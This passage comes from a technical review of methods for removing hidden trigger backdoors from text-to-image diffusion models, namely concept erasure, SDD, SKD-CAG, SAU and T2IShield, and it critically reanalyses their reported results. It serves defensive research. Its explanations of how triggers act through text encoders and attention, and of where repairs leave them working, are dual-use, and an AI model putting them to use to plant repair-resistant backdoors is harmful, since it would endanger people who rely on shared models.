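The more strongly an image suggests the concept, the less likely it becomes, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. A denoiser's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of the log probability, so taking logarithms and gradients gives a target for the student:

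$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is how much the concept changes the prediction. Ordinary sampling adds this difference, and erasure subtracts it. If one entry of the prediction is 1.0 for the empty prompt and 1.4 for the concept, the target is 0.6 when $\eta$ is 1 and -0.2 when $\eta$ is 3.

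At each training step, the student partly generates an image from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Training then moves the student's prediction for the name toward the target computed from these two predictions. The procedure needs no images from outside the model.

A larger $\eta$ removes more of the concept but does more harm to other concepts. After erasing nudity, Gandikota and colleagues had the model generate images of ten kinds of everyday object and checked whether a classifier could still recognise them.

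| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The result also depends on which weights are trained. Training only the cross-attention layers removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, while training the other layers also removed parts of his style from pictures in the style of other painters. Since a text trigger acts only through the prompt, training cross-attention looks like the better way to remove a backdoor without affecting other prompts.

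*Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the target to the prediction for the empty prompt, which is the formula above with $\eta$ set to 0. Its method, SDD, takes this prediction from the student itself but blocks training from changing it directly. A second model, whose weights are a running average of the student's, supplies the partly generated images and is the model that people use afterwards. The averaging limits forgetting. While SDD was removing Van Gogh's style, the student began to produce photorealistic images when prompted for his "Sunflowers", but the averaged model still produced paintings of sunflowers.

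On prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body", SDD cut the share of nude images from 74.2% to 1.7%, while the method of Gandikota and colleagues, with $\eta$ at 3, reached 14.3%. When Kim and colleagues removed 20 harmful concepts at once, the gap widened, with SDD at 12.6% and the other method at 47.4%. They argue that subtracting many directions together lets them cancel one another. *All but One* (2023) criticises both methods for distorting the content and layout of images before the concept is fully removed.

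### A trigger is not a concept

Kim and colleagues also discuss a method by Kumari and colleagues that replaces a concept with a broader one, such as "Grumpy Cat" with "cat". They object that "nudity" and "violence" have no obvious replacement. A prompt containing a meaningless trigger can be replaced with the same prompt without the trigger, so removing a trigger is closer to replacing a concept than to erasing one.

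Suppose the prediction at a position inside the attacker's patch is 1.0 for the empty prompt, 1.2 for "a castle on a hill" and 3.0 for the castle prompt with the trigger. The correct prediction for the triggered prompt is 1.2. Applying the erasure formula to the whole triggered prompt with $\eta$ at 1 gives -1.0, which moves away from the castle as well as the patch. SDD's target would be 1.0, which also removes the castle. If the repairer applies the formula to the trigger alone, the only meaning to subtract is the attacker's, and the student isn't taught how to draw the castle when the prompt contains both.

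The experiments fit this reasoning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that the method of Gandikota and colleagues blurred the whole picture instead of removing just the patch. Wang and colleagues tested UCE, which recalculates the key and value matrices in a single step, on a backdoor triggered by a zero-width space. UCE stopped the backdoor, but FID on clean prompts rose from 39 to 129. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the difficulty of precisely editing a token that has no clear meaning.

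When the trigger is an ordinary phrase, erasing it doesn't restore its normal meaning. If "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, making the phrase equivalent to an empty prompt removes the zebra but doesn't bring back the dog. Erasing the backdoor target instead, such as a black-and-white style, would stop the trigger from producing that style but would also prevent users from getting it when they ask for it.

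### Erasure since 2025

Much of the newer work tries to protect neighbouring concepts or extends erasure to other kinds of model. *CRCE* (2025) criticises the method of Gandikota and colleagues for not considering which related concepts should be erased or kept along with the named one. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) deals with successive erasure requests, where each edit can disturb the others. The same could happen in an encoder with 32 backdoors if someone repaired them one at a time. RECE, one of the methods compared in that paper, alternates between editing the model and deriving an adversarial embedding to edit next. A similar search might find trigger variants that still work after a repair.

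Newer kinds of models are also being trained with a frozen teacher. *FADE* (2026) applies the formula of Gandikota and colleagues to video generators. Its teacher is a model that another technique has already partly cleaned, so the student only has to erase what remains. *Obliviate* (2026) works on autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, and finds the same trade-off as earlier work. Raising $\eta$ generally erases more, but it greatly reduces image quality on EMU3-Gen, one of the paper's models. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) departs further from distillation by treating erasure as maximising a reward. It applies this method to flow-matching models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.

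None of these changes provides a better target for trigger repair than the clean prompt. They may be more useful for $L_{\text{keep}}$, because they account more closely for which other prompts an edit might damage.

### Repairing the text encoder

If the backdoor is in the text encoder, the repair can compare embeddings instead of noise predictions. Replacing the target prompt with the clean prompt in the attack of Struppek and colleagues gives

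$$L_{\text{encoder}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{p\in X}d\bigl(E_T(p),E_S(p\oplus\rho)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\bigl(E_T(w),E_S(w)\bigr)$$

$E_T$ is the frozen teacher encoder, $E_S$ is the student, and $X$ and $X'$ are separate batches of prompts. The first sum removes the trigger's effect, and the second preserves the encoder's behavior on clean prompts. This method is derived from the attack and has not been tested as a repair. It should take little compute, since it needs only text and the attack it reverses takes about a minute. The closest experiment is the nudity removal by Struppek and colleagues, which used the same kind of loss on an encoder without a backdoor.

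An emoji trigger complicates the repair because it shifts the words after it, and each token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. If an emoji is placed before "a dog on a sofa", the student's second vector depends only on the emoji and "a", while the teacher's second vector, computed from the clean prompt, depends on "a dog". A loss that compares the vectors position by position would therefore train the student to predict a word it hasn't processed yet. The target-prompt attack avoids this problem because its target is fixed, so the student can learn the same sequence of vectors for every input. The repairer would have to match the vectors word by word and choose a separate, harmless target for the emoji's own vector. A look-alike letter needs similar care because it can split one token into several.

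Choosing a teacher for the encoder raises the same problems as choosing one for the denoiser. In particular, if the suspect encoder has to be its own teacher, the second sum preserves any semantic drift.

Research on removing backdoors from CLIP offers some indirect evidence for including the trigger in the training when the repairer knows it. According to *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), CleanCLIP fine-tunes the image and text encoders separately on clean data to break the link between triggers and their labels. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that methods like CleanCLIP easily remove triggers made of random noise, but not structured ones such as stripes or triangles. This suggests that clean data alone does not reliably remove backdoors from CLIP, though these triggers were in images, so the result may not carry over to text.

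## How does self-distillation with cross-attention guidance remove a trigger?

SKD-CAG, developed by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, trains a backdoored denoiser to respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. One loss compares the noise predictions for the clean and triggered prompts. A second compares the cross-attention maps behind those predictions, to keep the rest of the image close to what the model would have generated without the trigger.

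### What the repairer needs

The repairer must know the trigger and have full access to the tampered model's weights. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) made the same assumptions for an earlier method, SAU, in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*. They argue that a tampered model that still draws clean prompts correctly must have kept its knowledge of what those prompts mean, so it can serve as the reference for its own repair.

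SAU uses that knowledge to find where the trigger acts, by subtracting the average latent of clean images from the average latent of triggered ones. It then blends clean latents into those regions, most strongly where the trigger has the most effect. SAU corrects an image's latents, whereas SKD-CAG corrects the model's weights.

Someone who knows the trigger could also filter it out of every prompt before the model receives it. The model would then produce the same image as the teacher in SKD-CAG, which is the best the student could do on that prompt. Changing the weights is more useful if other people will run the model without the filter, or if the filter would miss variants of the trigger. Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a repairer may not be able to identify triggers accurately because they are so varied and well hidden.

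SKD-CAG trains only the denoiser. The text encoder therefore gives a triggered prompt the same embeddings before and after the repair, and the denoiser has to learn to produce the clean picture from them. This suits the backdoors in the experiments, which are in the denoiser because they follow the patch and style attacks of Zhai and colleagues.

### One training step

The repairer makes two copies of the tampered denoiser, a teacher and a student. Suppose the clean prompt is "a castle on a hill" and the trigger is "New Trigger", a phrase from one of the experiments. A training step then works as follows:

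1. Choose a noisy latent $z_t$ and its step number $t$, and give both to the teacher and the student.
2. Run the teacher on "a castle on a hill". Record its noise prediction and its cross-attention maps.
3. Run the student on "New Trigger a castle on a hill" and record the same things.
4. Compute the two losses, add them with their weights, and adjust the student's weights to reduce the total.

Because both models receive the same latent and start with identical weights, any difference between their outputs at first comes from the trigger.

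Neither loss uses the true noise in the latent, so the repairer doesn't need the captioned images that ordinary training requires. The repairer could instead use the tampered model to generate an image from the clean prompt, then add noise to that image to make the latent.

The noise-prediction loss, $L_{\text{pred}}$, has the same form as the removal loss, $L_{\text{remove}}$, but averages the squared differences between the two predictions instead of summing them.

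The reason for adding a loss on the maps is that cross-attention is the main route by which the prompt affects the picture in these models, as Li and colleagues note in their work on attention scaling. Let $O$ be the set of ordinary tokens, $R$ the set of trigger tokens and $N$ the number of image positions. For one layer, the cross-attention loss can take the form

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{N(|O|+|R|)}\left[\sum_{j\in O}\lVert M^S_j-M^T_j\rVert_2^2+\sum_{k\in R}\lVert M^S_k-G_k\rVert_2^2\right]$$

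$M^S_j$ and $M^T_j$ are the student's and teacher's maps for the same ordinary token. The first sum makes the student use "castle" in the same parts of the image as the teacher does. The teacher's prompt has no trigger, so there is no teacher map for the student to copy, and the second sum instead compares each trigger token's map with a chosen target $G_k$.

The total loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha L_{\text{attn}}$$

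where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the attention loss. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained each version of SKD-CAG for 75 epochs, or passes through the training set.

### Three targets for the trigger's map

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried a black image, Gaussian noise and the map of a random word as targets for the trigger's map.

The black image is zero everywhere, so training reduces the trigger's attention weight at every position. This target is compatible with the other tokens' targets because the teacher's tokens already account for all the weight at each position. If the student's other maps match the teacher's, almost none is left for the trigger. (The trigger pushes a little padding off the end of the fixed-length token list, which may free a small amount.) The noise and random-word targets can conflict with the ordinary tokens' targets, because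 giving the trigger some weight may leave too little for the ordinary tokens to match the teacher.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe the noise target as scattering the trigger's attention. Its effect depends on how the repairer generates the noise. If the noise averages zero and is redrawn at each training step, it gives the same training signal as a black image, on average, but with more random variation. Suppose the trigger's weight at one position is 0.5, and the target there is equally likely to be 0.3 or -0.3. The squared error is either 0.04 or 0.64, and the average is 0.34. That equals $0.5^2$, the error against a black image, plus 0.09, which doesn't depend on the student and so doesn't change the average training signal.

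If the noise has a positive average, for example because the repairer rescales it to look like a greyscale picture, training instead moves the trigger's attention map toward a uniform positive value, so the trigger keeps some weight everywhere. A map of (0.5, 0.1) might become (0.3, 0.3), with the same total weight spread evenly.

An even attention map could disrupt a patch, which has to appear in one corner, but it might leave a black-and-white style in place because the style affects the whole picture. This fits the results, in which noise removed the patch most reliably and the black image worked better on the style. For the patch, the black image preserved image quality slightly better. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the black image reduces attention to the trigger instead of only disrupting its location.

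The random word's map didn't work well. A likely reason is that such a map can still give the trigger a lot of weight in some part of the image. The trigger's value vector would then still affect that part, even though the map looks like an ordinary word's.

### A worked example

An invented example has two image positions and two tokens, the ordinary token "castle" and a trigger token. The target for the trigger's attention map is a black image, and the noise prediction has one number per position instead of four.

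| Quantity | Teacher or target | Student | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction | 0.2, -0.1 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| Map of "castle" | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.09, 0 |
| Map of the trigger | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.01 |

The noise-prediction loss is the average of the two squared differences in the first row:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\frac{0.16+0.16}{2}=0.16$$

The attention loss is the average over the four map entries:

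$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{0.09+0+0.25+0.01}{4}=0.0875$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the total is

$$L=0.5\times0.16+0.5\times0.0875=0.12375$$

The maps in the example also give some weight to tokens outside the table, such as padding. At the first position, these tokens have a combined weight of 0.3 in the teacher and 0.1 in the student. If training reduces the trigger's weight there from 0.5 to 0, "castle" can gain 0.3 and the tokens outside the table 0.2, so that every token's weight matches the teacher's.

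Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 doesn't necessarily give the two losses equal influence. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses 77 tokens, including padding, so the average attention weight is 1/77, or about 0.013. The squared differences between real maps are probably much smaller than those in the example, while noise predictions have no such limit. Scaling the maps differently, or summing the errors instead of averaging them, could therefore change the best value of $\alpha$.

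### Why matching the maps isn't enough

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues varied $\alpha$ to see how the balance between the losses affects removal:

| $\alpha$ | Removal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 1 | 0% |

The evidence that the chosen value, $\alpha=0.5$, is better than 0.3 is weak. The paper reports using 50 sample prompts, but 97% of 50 is 48.5, so either the number of images was different or one of the figures is wrong. In any case, a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance in a test of about this size. The result for $\alpha=1$ is much clearer, since training on the attention loss alone removed nothing.

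The paper's results don't establish why, but a likely reason is that the embeddings of the words after the trigger still carry information about it. In the paper's sample prompts, the trigger comes first, so every ordinary word follows it. Even a trigger at the end of a prompt usually has padding after it, and the denoiser receives the padding's embeddings too.

The maps determine how much weight each token gets, but a layer's output also depends on the tokens' value vectors. Suppose an image position gives "castle" a weight of 0.7 and "hill" a weight of 0.3, and their values, simplified to single numbers, are 1 and 0. The output is 0.7. If a trigger earlier in the prompt changes the values to 2 and 1, the output becomes 1.7 even if the weights stay the same. The maps match, so the attention loss is zero, but the layer still passes on the trigger's effect.

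To test this explanation, one could encode the triggered prompt and then replace the trigger's own vectors with those of padding tokens. If the tampered denoiser still draws the patch, the later tokens must carry enough information to activate the backdoor.

The backdoor may also lie partly in the weights that produce the values. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that trains both the key and value matrices to reproduce a clean model's response to the target prompt. Of the two, only the keys directly affect the map in the same layer. The values can affect maps in later layers by changing the image features, but those in the last cross-attention layer affect no map. Training on maps alone therefore gives no signal for correcting that layer's value matrix or any part of the denoiser after it.

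The noise-prediction loss covers these gaps because it compares the denoiser's final output. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used it without the attention loss ($\alpha=0$), it removed the patch, but the repaired model's pictures differed considerably from the originals. With both losses, and noise as the trigger's target, the pictures were much closer to the originals.

If the student's predictions matched the teacher's perfectly, both models would generate the same picture from the same starting noise, and the attention loss would be unnecessary. The changed pictures suggest that some errors remained after 75 epochs. Sampling magnifies such errors. With a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting, an error of 0.02 in the prediction for the triggered prompt becomes 0.15 in the combined prediction, and the sampler repeats this over many steps. Hertz and colleagues found that reusing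 a picture's attention maps preserves its composition, so the attention loss probably helps by correcting errors that would otherwise change the layout.

### Weighting by time step

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tested a version that gives the attention loss more weight at noisier steps:

$$L_{\text{attn,weighted}}=\frac{t}{T}\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

The attention loss has full weight at step $T$, where the latent is almost pure noise, and a tenth of that weight at step $T/10$. The researchers reasoned that the noisier steps determine the picture's structure, which matters most for removing the backdoor, while later steps add fine detail. They describe this as giving more weight to noise predictions at the noisier steps, but the formula changes only the attention loss.

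The weighted version produced slightly better pictures but didn't completely remove the backdoor. The comparison includes sample images for five prompts but no removal accuracy, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

Weighting the attention loss by $t/T$ also makes it weaker overall. If training samples all steps equally often, $t/T$ averages about one half. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an attention loss of similar size at every step, the noise-prediction loss then has about twice the weight of the attention loss, the same ratio as in an unweighted version with $\alpha=1/3$. A fair test of whether the noisier steps matter more would double the weighted attention loss so that its average size matches that of the unweighted loss.

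### Details of the implementation

The published description omits some details that could affect the repair. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues released their code and model weights, so other researchers can check what they ran.

The paper doesn't explicitly state that the teacher's weights stay fixed, but the method makes most sense if they do. If the student supplied its own targets, as in SDD, any damage to its response to clean prompts would carry over into those targets. Keeping a fixed copy needs little extra memory, since the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.x takes up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

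The repairer also has to match tokens between the two prompts. Adding a trigger moves all the later words, as in this example, where each word is one token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | a | castle | on | a | hill | padding | padding |
| Triggered prompt | New | Trigger | a | castle | on | a | hill |

The repairer has to pair the cross-attention map for "castle" at position 2 in the clean prompt with the map at position 4 in the triggered one. Comparing maps by position would pair "castle" with "Trigger" and train the student to use the trigger where the castle should be. Matching by spelling alone could also pair the wrong words, because "a" appears twice. If the trigger is in the middle of the prompt, only the words after it change position.

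Training on varied prompts may limit the damage to the model's output on clean prompts, but neither of SKD-CAG's losses measures this damage. Adding a loss for clean prompts would require only one more run of the student per training step, because the teacher has already computed its prediction for the clean prompt.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do include a term for clean inputs in UNMASK, the method they present in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. UNMASK repairs text generators that start with a fully masked answer and predict many words in parallel. As in SKD-CAG, the teacher is a copy of the tampered model run on clean prompts, and here its weights are explicitly frozen. Using 512 clean prompts without answers, they reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% while largely preserving performance on clean inputs. This supports the general approach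 but doesn't show how much the clean-input term would help an image model.

A loss for clean prompts should also cover the empty prompt, because the sampler uses it for every picture. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined prediction is 7.5 times the prediction for the user's prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction for the empty prompt. Even a small change to the empty-prompt prediction could therefore affect every picture, including those with no trigger in the prompt.

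## How well does self-distillation remove triggers?

Almost all the evidence for SKD-CAG comes from one experiment by its developers. The best versions of the method gave clean images for all 100 test prompts with a patch backdoor and for 93 of 100 with a style backdoor. But plain self-distillation, without the attention loss, did nearly as well.

### The experiment

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and two backdoors from Zhai and colleagues. One trigger added a patch in the top left corner of the image, and the other turned the whole image black and white. They used 10,000 captioned pictures from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. After each repair, they added the trigger to 100 randomly selected prompts, and people judged whether each image still had the patch or style.

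The comparison includes three other repairs:

- Fine-tuning reversal trains the tampered model for 200 epochs on the original photographs, with the trigger in their captions. It needs clean images that a repairer usually doesn't have.
- Concept erasure is the method of Gandikota and colleagues, which trains the model to move away from whatever the trigger adds. It ran for 400 epochs.
- Plain self-distillation uses only the noise-prediction loss. Like SKD-CAG, it ran for 75 epochs.

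The table gives the removal accuracy and CLIP-IQA score for each method. The last three rows are versions of SKD-CAG with different targets for the trigger's attention map.

| Method | Patch: removal | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: removal | Style: CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model, no repair | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
| Fine-tuning reversal | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
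| Plain self-distillation | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

The first row has no removal accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered prompts already gave clean images before any repair. If that share is $b$ and the removal accuracy is $r$, the repair has fixed roughly this share of the images that would otherwise have shown the target:

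$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

The black-and-white backdoor of Zhai and colleagues failed on 24.3% of triggered prompts. If the one in this experiment failed equally often, SKD-CAG, with its score of 93%, fixed about 91% of the affected images, and concept erasure, with its score of 59%, fixed about 46%. This correction matters less for the patch, which usually appears more reliably.

On the patch backdoor, concept erasure's removal accuracy was only 9% after 200 epochs, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600. CLIP-IQA had already fallen from 0.6496 before the repair to 0.5914 at 200 epochs, which contradicts Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues' claim that image quality stays the same with shorter training and falls with longer training. On the style backdoor, concept erasure had one of the higher quality scores. It may have done less harm there because moving away from black and white should lead toward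 colour.

The SKD-CAG paper claims that its method outperforms existing approaches, but the comparison leaves out *T2IShield*, which offered a repair for text-trigger backdoors in 2024. Concept erasure is a weak substitute for *T2IShield* as a baseline.

### The two headline scores

The paper's abstract reports removal accuracies of 100% for the patch and 93% for the style, but these figures come from different versions of SKD-CAG. The version with a Gaussian noise target scored 100% on the patch but 85% on the style, lower than plain self-distillation. The version with a black image target scored 98% on the patch and 93% on the style.

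A repairer could reasonably choose a version to suit the backdoor, because SKD-CAG requires the trigger, and the repairer can put it in a few prompts to see the target. But the team seems to have picked the best version for each backdoor using the same test scores it reports, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. For someone who wants a single version, the black image looks like the better choice, because it did well on both backdoors and had the highest CLIP-IQA score on each.

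With only 100 prompts, the true success rates could differ noticeably from the reported ones. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For 100 successes out of 100, the lower end is the rate $q$ at which a run of 100 successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$q^{100}=0.025,\qquad q\approx0.964$$

The interval is therefore 96.4% to 100%. At the lower end, about one triggered prompt in 28 would still produce the patch. For 93 out of 100, the interval is 86.1% to 97.1%.

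These intervals account only for chance in the test images. A second training run could give a different result, but the paper reports a single score for each method and no measure of variation between runs. It also doesn't state how many people judged the images or whether they knew which method had produced them. Judges are unlikely to disagree about a patch in a corner, but they might disagree about a picture with faded colours or a subject with little colour to begin with, such as a starry sky.

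### Does attention guidance help?

Plain self-distillation scored 97% on the patch and 90% on the style. The best guided version beat it by three percentage points in each case. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if two methods really have the same success rate. These are the results when the test is applied to the published scores:

| Comparison | Backdoor | Clean images out of 100 | Two-sided $p$ |
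|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise and plain | Patch | 100 and 97 | 0.25 |
| Black image and plain | Patch | 98 and 97 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise and plain | Style | 85 and 90 | 0.39 |
| Black image and plain | Style | 93 and 90 | 0.61 |
| Black image and fine-tuning reversal | Style | 93 and 81 | 0.02 |

The first comparison had three failures in 200 images, all with the plain method. If both methods were equally reliable, all three would fall among the same method's 100 images about a quarter of the time.

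Fisher's test treats the two sets of images as independent, but the methods were probably tested on the same 100 prompts. A paired test uses only the prompts where one method succeeded and the other failed. On the patch there were three, and guidance succeeded on all of them, so the probability is $2\times(1/2)^3$, again 0.25. On the style, a three-point gap can't give a probability below 0.25, however the successes and failures matched up.

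Guidance may still have a modest effect on removal that the test was too small to detect. Plain self-distillation would have needed six failures on the patch, against none for the guided version, to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the rates of 97% and 100% held with 200 prompts per method, $p$ would be about 0.03.

The advantage of guided self-distillation over fine-tuning reversal on the style backdoor is better supported, though it is one of several possible comparisons and uses the best of three guided versions. Plain self-distillation also beat fine-tuning reversal there, by nine points ($p\approx0.11$), so the result supports distillation more than it supports guidance.

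Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues argue for guidance on the grounds that its pictures stay closer to the originals. This would be a benefit, since someone repairing a model wants to change as little as possible. But they offer only sample images for readers to compare by eye, and don't measure similarity across the 100 prompts.

CLIP-IQA can't settle the matter, because it scores each picture without comparing it to the original. On the patch backdoor, plain self-distillation scored 0.6932, between the Gaussian version's 0.6891 and the black image's 0.7071. The paper gives no spread for these averages, so the differences may be noise.

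### When only part of the trigger is known

Someone repairing a model may have found only part of the trigger. To test this, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues repaired a patch backdoor whose full trigger was "New Trigger", using only one of the two words in the repair training. They then tested the repaired model with the full phrase.

| Words used in the repair | Removal accuracy | CLIP-IQA |
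|---|---|---|
| "New Trigger" | 100% | 0.6891 |
| "New" | 99% | 0.7045 |
| "Trigger" | 95% | 0.6961 |

A repair based on half the phrase therefore also worked against the whole phrase, at least for this backdoor. The difference between 95% and 100% is close to statistical significance ($p\approx0.06$), so repairing with "Trigger" alone may be somewhat less effective.

The result would be easier to interpret if the team had reported how often each word produced the patch on its own before the repair. Zhai and colleagues found that parts of the phrase "I love diffusion" could activate their backdoor until they changed the training. If "New" alone already produced the patch here, the repairer had a working trigger, and the experiment was close to an ordinary repair. If "New" had no effect on its own, the student's noise prediction would have matched the teacher's almost from the start, and most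 of the training signal would have come from the attention loss, whose Gaussian version the team designed to scatter attention to that word across the whole image. That would be a stronger result and good evidence for guidance. The team could distinguish the two cases by generating 100 images with "New" in the prompt before the repair, or by repeating the partial-trigger test with plain self-distillation.

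The team considers it reasonable to expect partial knowledge of the trigger in most practical cases, and concludes that the method remains very effective in all of them. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment covers only one two-word trigger, "New Trigger", the patch backdoor and the Gaussian version of SKD-CAG. A zero-width space is a single character, so a repairer can't know only part of it, and knowing one word of a long sentence may help much less than knowing half of "New Trigger".

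If the trigger is an ordinary word such as "New", distillation might also weaken the student's response to "New York" or "a new car", because the student learns to ignore "New" at the start of a prompt. The CLIP-IQA scores don't rule this out, because they don't depend on the prompt.

### Spatial Attention Unlearning

The same team had reported a 100% score on the patch backdoor four months earlier, with Spatial Attention Unlearning (SAU). Jha and colleagues use two masks to decide where to blend clean latents into a triggered one. The primary mask $m_p$ marks the regions that most resemble the trigger's average effect, and the secondary mask $m_s$ marks a wider area around them. The corrected latent is

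$$h=(1-m_p)(1-m_s)\,h_{\text{trig}}+s\,m_p\,h_{\text{clean}}+\frac{s}{2}\,m_s\,h_{\text{clean}}$$

where $h_{\text{trig}}$ and $h_{\text{clean}}$ are the triggered and clean latents and $s$ sets the strength of the correction. A slight blur then hides the edges.

Outside both masks, the formula leaves the triggered latent unchanged. Inside them, the weights don't add up to one. If $s$ is 1 and each mask is either 0 or 1, the result is 1.5 times the clean latent where both masks apply, and half the clean latent where only the secondary mask applies. Setting $s$ to 2/3 would correct the first region, but the second would need $s$ to be 2. Either the released images come from a slightly different formula, or the correction distorts the areas it is supposed to restore.

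Despite its name, SAU doesn't appear to make the model unlearn anything, since Jha and colleagues describe no training loss and no change to the weights. Anyone who runs the same weights without the correction still has a working backdoor. The correction also requires blending in a clean latent. If that latent comes from the same prompt without the trigger, the user has already generated the picture SAU is meant to recover.

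SAU removed the patch from all of the more than 100 test images, with a CLIP-IQA score of 0.7023, which is between the scores of the Gaussian and black-image versions of SKD-CAG. For the style backdoor, the paper gives no removal accuracy and claims only partial mitigation. A black-and-white style affects the whole picture, so there is no particular region for a mask to pick out. The 100% figure in the abstract applies only to the patch backdoor, although it comes just after a mention of both kinds.

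The SAU and SKD-CAG papers list the same scores, to the last digit, for fine-tuning reversal, concept erasure and the unrepaired patch model. The papers evidently share these results, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The later paper, SKD-CAG, doesn't include SAU in its comparison.

### What CLIP-IQA cannot detect

Neither metric in these experiments measures whether the image matches the prompt, so a repaired model could score well on both and still generate the wrong image.

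CLIP-IQA scores can even fail to reveal the backdoor. The unrepaired style model scored 0.7016, almost the same as plain self-distillation's 0.7046, because a black-and-white photograph can look as good as a colour one. Fine-tuning reversal produced far more colour images than the unrepaired model probably did, yet it scored only 0.6374. This may be because it trains on everyday snapshots, which look less polished than Stable Diffusion's usual output.

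A further gap is that the paper gives no separate score for clean prompts after the repair.

*BackdoorDM* uses several measures that would help. Some of them rely on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to judge what a picture contains. The benchmark's preservation success rate (PSR) is the share of triggered prompts for which the image keeps everything the user requested apart from what the attacker meant to change. Its accuracy measure (ACC) is the share of clean prompts that yield the requested content. LPIPS uses a trained image-recognition network to measure how different two pictures look, with lower values for more similar pictures. The same measures could test a repair such as SKD-CAG:

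| Possible damage | Measure | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The picture doesn't match the request | CLIP score | The repaired model's image and the prompt without the trigger |
| Part of the request disappears | PSR | The image for a triggered prompt and the rest of that prompt |
| The content is right but the picture has changed | LPIPS | The student's triggered image and the teacher's clean image, from the same starting noise |
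| Clean prompts no longer work | ACC and FID | Images for clean prompts before and after the repair |

The LPIPS comparison would test the main argument for attention guidance. If guidance keeps the picture closer to the original, the guided student should have a lower average LPIPS than the plain student over the same prompts. SKD-CAG's code and weights are public, so the test would require little more than generating the images.

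### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of the SKD-CAG scores. Wang and colleagues cite both SKD-CAG and SAU in their work on noise-prediction jumps, but a citation doesn't confirm the results.

*BackdoorDM* came too early to include SKD-CAG. It first appeared in February 2025 and was revised in July, a month before the SKD-CAG paper. It covers nine attacks and four defences, but two of the defences, Elijah and TERD, deal with triggers in the starting noise instead of the prompt. Of the two that deal with text triggers, the one from Chew and colleagues rewords the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The other, *T2IShield*, is the only defence in the benchmark that repairs a model with a text trigger by changing its weights.

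Those tests don't overlap with the SKD-CAG experiment either. The benchmark's February version tests the two text defences on backdoors that produce a fixed image or replace an object, but not on patches or styles. On object backdoors, *T2IShield* reportedly reduces the attack success rate to zero, a perfect score if judged on removal accuracy alone, but PSR and ACC also fall to zero. Taken at face value, these results mean that the repaired model no longer draws what the user asked for, even on clean prompts, though such a complete collapse might instead come from an error in the set-up or the table.

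## Can a backdoor be removed when the trigger is unknown?

SKD-CAG needs at least part of the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a tampered model usually knows none of it. Researchers have tried three approaches to this problem.

| Approach | What the defender needs | What may remain in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the trigger, then unlearn it | A flagged prompt and access to the weights | The whole backdoor if the search picks the wrong word |
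| Repair the model using the whole flagged prompt | A flagged prompt, access to the weights and a second model | Backdoors with other triggers |
| Change every prompt before the model receives it | A tool that rewrites prompts | The whole backdoor |

### Searching for the trigger

*T2IShield* looks for the trigger by repeatedly cutting a flagged prompt in half. It assumes that only the half with the trigger will still produce the attacker's picture.

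Suppose the trigger is "latte", the target is a picture of a cat, and the flagged prompt is "a small boat on a calm lake latte". The search works as follows:

1. Generate an image from the full prompt, which shows the cat.
2. Generate an image from "a small boat on". It shows a boat, so discard this half.
3. Generate an image from "a calm lake latte". It shows the cat, so keep this half.
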